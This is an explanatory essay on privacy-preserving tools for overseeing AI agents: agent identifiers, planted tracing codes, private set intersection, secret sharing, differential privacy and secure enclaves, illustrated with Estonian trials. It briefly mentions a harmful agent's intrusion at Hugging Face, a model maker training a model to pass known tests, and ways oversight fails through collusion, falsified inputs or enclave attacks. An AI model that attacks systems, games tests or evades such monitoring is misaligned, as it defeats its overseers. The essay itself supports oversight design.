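Suppose the loan agent attached the same random label to its email searches, its request to the comparison service and its loan application. An investigator with all three logs could sort the entries by label and follow the agent's actions from search to application. This is the simplest way to join records, but it also reveals the most, because the investigator gets a full record for every customer.

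Replacing names with codes gives only limited protection. Organisations often put each email address through a hash function, which always turns the same input into the same scrambled output and is hard to reverse. But anyone with a list of real addresses can hash them all and look for matches. Two regulators can prevent outsiders from doing this by adding a shared secret key, though either regulator could still test any address.

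Several recent proposals would give AI agents their own identifiers. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) calls for every audit log entry to include a unique agent identifier tied to the model version. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a persistent identifier for each running copy of an agent. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) would bind every request and transaction to a verifiable identity, so investigators could find out who started a task even after several agents had passed it along.

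Sharing the model version is fairly harmless. It lets a regulator connect complaints about 30 companies' products to one faulty update without revealing anything about any customer. An identifier for one running agent is more sensitive. If the agent works for a single person, the identifier effectively identifies that person, and a company or police force with enough logs could track what they read, borrow and buy. A new identifier for each task would reduce this risk. It would connect the steps of one loan application, but it would not show that the same customer borrows another £200 every Friday.

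Governments face the same choice with citizens' records. Austria derives a different personal identifier for each area of government from one secret number, so tax and health officials cannot directly match their files. The office that can calculate all the identifiers needs particularly good protection.

### Asking one question at a time

Ten matched records are usually enough to tell the two worlds apart, so the financial regulator could choose ten of its 500 users at random and ask the data protection authority whether the agent had read each user's health email. The regulators would exchange ten names instead of 500, but the financial regulator would still learn something private about each of the ten.

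A query can also connect a harmful agent to the account behind it. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Owns This Agent?* that the victim sees what the agent does, while the model maker has the account records, and neither can easily find the other's evidence. In July's attack, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and OpenAI separately noticed strange activity in its own test, but Hugging Face could not tell from the attack traffic which company to contact.

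Chocron and colleagues propose a temporary linking identifier instead of a permanent one.

1. An authorised body puts a distinctive string, such as an invented reference code, into something the agent will read.
2. It records when the agent reads the string, then sends the string and a narrow time window to the model makers.
3. Each model maker searches its own logs for that window and ranks the sessions that match.
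4. The company with a match can warn or suspend the account, or pass the details on through a legal process.

Other customers' sessions never leave the model maker. Chocron and colleagues found that such codes identified the right session almost perfectly in tests where the agent's operator was not trying to hide. Ordinary processing can still lose a code, for example when speech recognition transcribes it wrongly or the agent summarises a page before sending it to the model. The method depends on the model maker searching honestly, and it does not cover agents that run entirely on their operators' own computers.

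### Counting an overlap without exchanging names

Private set intersection lets two organisations find what their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. The ICO's *Private set intersection (PSI)* explains that the result can be the matching entries or only a count of them. The two regulators need only the count, which they can get with a widely used method based on raising values to secret powers.

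1. Both regulators turn each user's email address into a number, using the same public rule.
2. The data protection authority raises each of its numbers to a secret power and sends the results to the financial regulator.
3. The financial regulator raises them to a secret power of its own, shuffles them and sends them back.
4. The financial regulator also raises its own users' numbers to its secret power and sends those. The data protection authority raises them to its power.
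5. The data protection authority now has two lists that both secret powers have masked, and it counts the entries that appear on both.

This works because the order of the powers makes no difference. Suppose a user's number is 5 and the secret powers are 3 and 2. One order gives 5³ = 125 and then 125² = 15,625. The other gives 5² = 25 and then 25³ = 15,625. Anyone could reverse the masking with numbers this small, so real systems use enormous powers and keep only the remainders after dividing by a very large number, which makes reversing it impractical. The shuffle in step 3 stops the data protection authority from telling which of its users matched.

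But the answer itself can reveal private information about individuals. If the overlap is 500, the data protection authority learns that everyone on its list saw the loan, and better cryptography could not prevent this. A dishonest regulator could also submit a list with one real customer, Anna, and 499 invented ones. An overlap of 1 would reveal that the agent had read Anna's health email.

Ion, Kreuter and colleagues describe in *On Deploying Secure Computing* how Google already uses a version of this method to measure whether advertisements lead to purchases. One side attaches an amount to each person on its list, and the calculation produces how many people appear on both lists and the total of their amounts. The financial regulator could attach the interest each customer paid and learn the total interest paid by customers with health email.

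*Labeled Delegated PSI and its Applications in the Public Sector* (Verslype, Kerschbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built with a government body that links citizens' tax and health records. The body currently receives identifiable records and removes the names after matching them. In the new system, each data provider encrypts its records so that the body can decrypt a record only if that person appears in every provider's list. With three providers and about a million records each, finding the matches took 10 seconds on a fast local network. Sending short encrypted records added 3 to 7 seconds.

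A provider can also set a minimum overlap, below which its records stay locked. But the linking body still learns the size of the overlap, so this would not stop the trick with Anna. Verslype and colleagues also assume that the linking body does not collude with any provider, and that all providers use exactly the same identifier for a person. Matching on misspelt names or old addresses is possible but much slower.

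A related method can find suspects whom nobody has identified in advance. CANARIE, which runs a network for more than 700 Canadian research and educational institutions, collects its members' network logs in readable form to look for intruders. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) proposes a way to find only the internet addresses that appear in several institutions' logs, without giving one organisation all the logs. Model makers could look for accounts in the same way. A customer who sends a few slightly odd requests to each of five companies might not seem worth reporting to any one of those companies, but would appear in the overlap between their logs.

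### Adding up secret numbers

Secure multi-party computation can do more than count an overlap. In principle, it can perform any calculation on several organisations' data while revealing only the result. Many versions use secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces that look random.

Suppose three banks would lose £20 million, £15 million and £25 million if a certain AI supplier failed. A regulator wants the total, but the banks do not want to show each other their figures. They agree to work modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits of any sum. Each bank splits its figure into three numbers, called shares, by picking two at random and choosing the third so that all three add up to the figure. Bank A's shares, for example, add up to 120, which becomes 20.

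| | Share for Bank A | Share for Bank B | Share for Bank C | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 37 | 58 | 25 | 20 |
| Bank B | 81 | 9 | 25 | 15 |
| Bank C | 44 | 70 | 11 | 25 |
| Total, modulo 100 | 62 | 37 | 61 | 60 |

Each bank adds up the shares it holds and announces the total. The three totals, 62, 37 and 61, add up to 160, which is 60 modulo 100, the correct answer in millions. Bank B has seen one of Bank A's shares, 58, but that share was equally likely whatever Bank A's exposure was. The banks must choose a modulus larger than any possible combined exposure, because with a modulus of 100, a true total of 130 would come out as 30.

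*Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (Abbe, Khandani and Lo, 2011) proposed a similar protocol after the financial crisis. Each pair of banks exchanges random numbers that later cancel out. The paper demonstrated the protocol on the property-related loans of Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo from 1986 to 2010. Those figures were already public, so the demonstration tested the arithmetic but not whether the banks would take part.

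A second run of the protocol can show how concentrated a risk is. The banks add up the squares of their exposures and divide by the square of the total. In the example, this gives (400 + 225 + 625) / 3,600, or about 0.35. Three equal exposures would give 0.33 and a single exposed bank would give 1, so the regulator learns that the risk is spread almost evenly without learning how much each bank holds. *Applications of Secure Multi-Party Computation in Financial Services* (2026) describes how banks could jointly calculate more complex measures, such as the loss they should expect in a very bad month.

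The protocol keeps each bank's exposure private only if the banks follow the steps and do not collude. If Banks A and B share their exposures with each other, they can subtract both from the total of 60 to find Bank C's. The protocol also cannot verify that the figures are true. Abbe and colleagues argue that banks would have little reason to lie once their figures were private, since they hide them mainly to protect trade secrets. That is only partly convincing, because Archegos allegedly misled its banks so that it could keep trading, and a bank that wants its regulator to underestimate the risk would still benefit from reporting a false number. Abbe and colleagues accept that random inspections and penalties would still be necessary.

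### The Estonian trials

Estonia has tested secure computation on a national scale. In 2013, its tax board estimated that the country was losing more than €220 million a year in unpaid value-added tax. The government wanted a law requiring companies to report their invoices so that software could compare what buyers and sellers had declared. The president blocked the law, objecting to "a database containing almost all of Estonia's business secrets".

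The technology company Cybernetica then built a prototype that would not need such a database. Bogdanov, Jõemets and colleagues describe it in *How the Estonian Tax and Customs Board Evaluated a Tax Fraud Detection System*. Each company would split its figures into three shares, one each for the tax board, the Estonian Traders Association and a government registry centre. The three organisations' computers would work together to find buyers who claimed more purchases from a seller than the seller had declared. The tax board would see only a risk score for each company, and would ask for the invoices of the risky ones.

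Bogdanov and colleagues used generated test data to estimate that processing a month of the country's transactions would take ten days on hardware costing €20,000, compared with three days for the board's existing process. Officials accepted that the prototype was more secure but worried that the other two hosts would have to know which fraud checks it ran. A regulator looking for steering would have the same worry if a lender's trade association ran one of the computers. The president let a revised law pass, and the tax board went ahead with an ordinary, unencrypted system.

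The speed problem was easier to fix. In *Sharemind*, a presentation on Cybernetica's software, Siim reports that a later version processed 100 million simulated transactions in 2 hours and 48 minutes when all the computers were in one US region, at a cloud computing cost of $126. With computers in two European regions, it took 5 hours and 5 minutes and cost $223. Technical problems stopped the largest test across the Atlantic, and the team could not afford to repeat it. All the computers belonged to one cloud provider. Siim notes that a real system should use three, because otherwise one company could in principle reach every share.

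A second trial used real records. Estonian universities suspected that computing students were dropping out because they had taken jobs, but tax secrecy prevented researchers from checking. *Students and Taxes* (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2016) describes how three organisations jointly analysed more than ten million tax records and about 620,000 education records without seeing them. Computing undergraduates turned out to work no more than other undergraduates.

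Preparing the data took 384 hours and 35 minutes of computing, or 16 days. In a test that Siim reports, improvements made after the study reduced the time from 345 hours to 5. The software also mishandled missing values and counted most students as having no income, which took six days to correct. An analyst then used the old script by mistake, which added another eight days. Another error gave students the wrong study status but produced plausible graphs, so the analysts found it very late. Some graphs stayed wrong because the hosts shut down the system on the agreed date. Analysts who can't look at individual records lose one of the usual ways to notice that something is odd.

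The study was nevertheless more accurate than the usual alternative. In a parallel version, researchers removed anyone who did not share certain characteristics with at least two other people, which shrank the sample by 10% to 30%. Overseers should be wary of that kind of anonymisation, since the people an AI system harms may well be unusual.

### Sharing a key among several holders

In the student study, any of the three hosts could stop the analysis by turning off its server. This gave data owners control, but an oversight system with the same design would fail if any one host dropped out. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way around this in 1979. In his k-of-n scheme, n people each hold a share of a secret. Any k of them can recover it together, and any smaller group learns nothing about it.

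The simplest useful case is 2-of-3, which works because two points determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is 20 and all arithmetic is modulo the prime 101. The person who sets up the scheme picks a random slope, say 37, and calculates 20 + 37x for x = 1, 2 and 3. The three shares are 57, 94 and 30 (the last is 131 − 101). The first two holders subtract 57 from 94 to get the slope, 37, and then subtract the slope from 57 to get 20. A single holder with the share 57 learns nothing about the secret, because every possible secret fits that share with some slope. A 3-of-5 scheme replaces the line with a curve that three points determine.

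The secret could be the key to a store of linked records about AI agents, with shares held by a financial regulator, a data protection authority, a consumer body, a court and an ombudsman. Suppose each holder independently has a 5% chance a year of losing its share to a thief, and a separate 5% chance of being unable to use it when needed.

| Who can open the records | Chance that a thief can | Chance that overseers cannot |
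|---|---|---|
| One holder alone | 5% | 5% |
| Any one of five | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| Any three of five | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| All five together | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

Requiring three of the five holders makes both theft and lockout about 40 times less likely than with a single holder. Much of that advantage disappears if the holders share a weakness. If one percentage point of each holder's 5% theft risk comes from a flaw in key-storage software that they all use, the chance of theft rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. It would be safer for the holders to use different software, even if that made the system harder to run. There is also a risk when they use the key, because a thief who controls the computer where the holders reassemble it needs no shares. Some systems avoid this by letting each holder carry out part of the decryption separately.

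### Adding noise to the answer

An exact count can expose someone if overseers ask for it twice. If the overlap between the two lists is 250, and falls to 249 when the financial regulator leaves Anna off its list, then the regulator can tell that the agent must have read Anna's health email.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise. A method of producing statistics is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set of results S,

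P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S).

A small ε means nobody can learn much about one person from the result. If ε is 0.1, adding or removing Anna can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely.

For a count, it is enough to add noise from a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked bell shape, with a scale of 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, the scale is 10, and the noise shifts the count by more than 50 less than 1% of the time, so the regulators could easily tell an overlap of 250 from one of 500. Milder steering, with an overlap of 300, is harder to detect. With a cutoff of 275, noise would lead them to the wrong answer about 4% of the time, whether the true overlap was 250 or 300.

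Noise does not protect anyone if regulators can keep asking the same question, because the average of 100 noisy answers would usually be within two or three of the true count. Overseers therefore need a privacy budget, which limits the sum of the ε values for all their questions. Questions about one suspected harm leave less of the budget for investigating others, and an agency that uses it up must wait for new data or accept weaker privacy.

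It also matters who adds the noise. If the data protection authority calculates the exact size of the overlap before adding noise, it already knows the sensitive number. *PrivacyGo* (2025) discusses earlier work that adds noise to the size of an overlap when only one side learns the result, and argues that in its own setting both sides must generate the noise together.

### Running the analysis in a sealed part of a chip

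A secure enclave is a part of a processor that even the computer's owner should not be able to read. The regulators agree on a program, such as one that matches their lists and prints one number. The chip loads the program and signs a statement of exactly which code is running, a step known as attestation. The regulators check the statement, send their encrypted records, and receive the result. Enclaves run at close to normal speed and can do complex analysis, such as running an AI model, that would be very slow with secret shares.

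Secure enclaves could also help when a model maker doesn't want to hand its model to an outside tester, and the tester doesn't want to reveal its questions because the company could train the model to pass. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that runs safety tests on a model inside an enclave and produces evidence of which tests were run on which model. They tried it with Meta's Llama 3.1. A regulator could check that evidence without seeing the model or the questions, but would also need proof that customers were using the same model.

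Unlike secret sharing, an enclave puts all the raw records in one place, so a break-in can expose them all. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to spy on the connection between a processor and its memory. They extracted keys that protect enclaves on recent Intel and AMD chips and used them to forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a company under investigation would have if the regulator's enclave ran in its data centre. The regulator should therefore at least choose who hosts the machine.

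### Questions nobody thought to ask

All these methods work best when overseers already know what they are looking for. Counting the overlap, like the test with planted emails, works only if somebody suspects that health email matters. If the agent reacted to emails about divorce instead, the count would look normal. Analysts with raw data can notice a strange pattern and investigate it, but in the Estonian student study, the software ran only the queries in the approved plan. Overseers could use secure computation to test hundreds of possible links at once, but they would then need to account for links that appear by chance, and each extra result could reveal a little more about individuals.

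Secure computation also can't correct records that were false or incomplete when they were entered. If the money-management company deletes evidence that its agent read a health email, the data protection authority's list will be too short, and the overlap will be wrong even though the data stayed private. Secure computation can check two sources against each other, as the Estonian prototype did with buyers' and sellers' records, but only if the overseers have arranged to collect both.

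Data protection law may still apply. Estonia's data protection regulator decided, before the GDPR, that the student study did not process personal data and so needed no permission. Researchers at the University of Göttingen reached the same view but warned that each new study would need its own check. The education ministry had also sent a list of student IDs directly to the tax board to simplify the calculation. That transfer clearly did involve processing personal data, and it required a separate contract.

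In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data is not always personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people in it. The ruling may help the organisations that run the computers, but it does less for the body that supplies the records, because that body can still identify everyone in them. SCL's *ICO publishes draft guidance on privacy enhancing technologies* (2022) reports the UK regulator's view that such technologies are no "silver bullet", and that an organisation's use of data must still be lawful, fair and transparent.

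Some overseers may not need privacy technologies. *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (2024) argues that they are most valuable when the parties cannot trust each other or a third party, or when it is unclear whether sharing the data would invade privacy too much. Two regulators with legal authority to share data and 500 names each could give their lists to one trusted analyst, who could count the overlap in a few minutes and delete the files. The case for cryptography is stronger when competing AI companies need to compare millions of customers every night, since each would otherwise have to show its rivals who its customers are.
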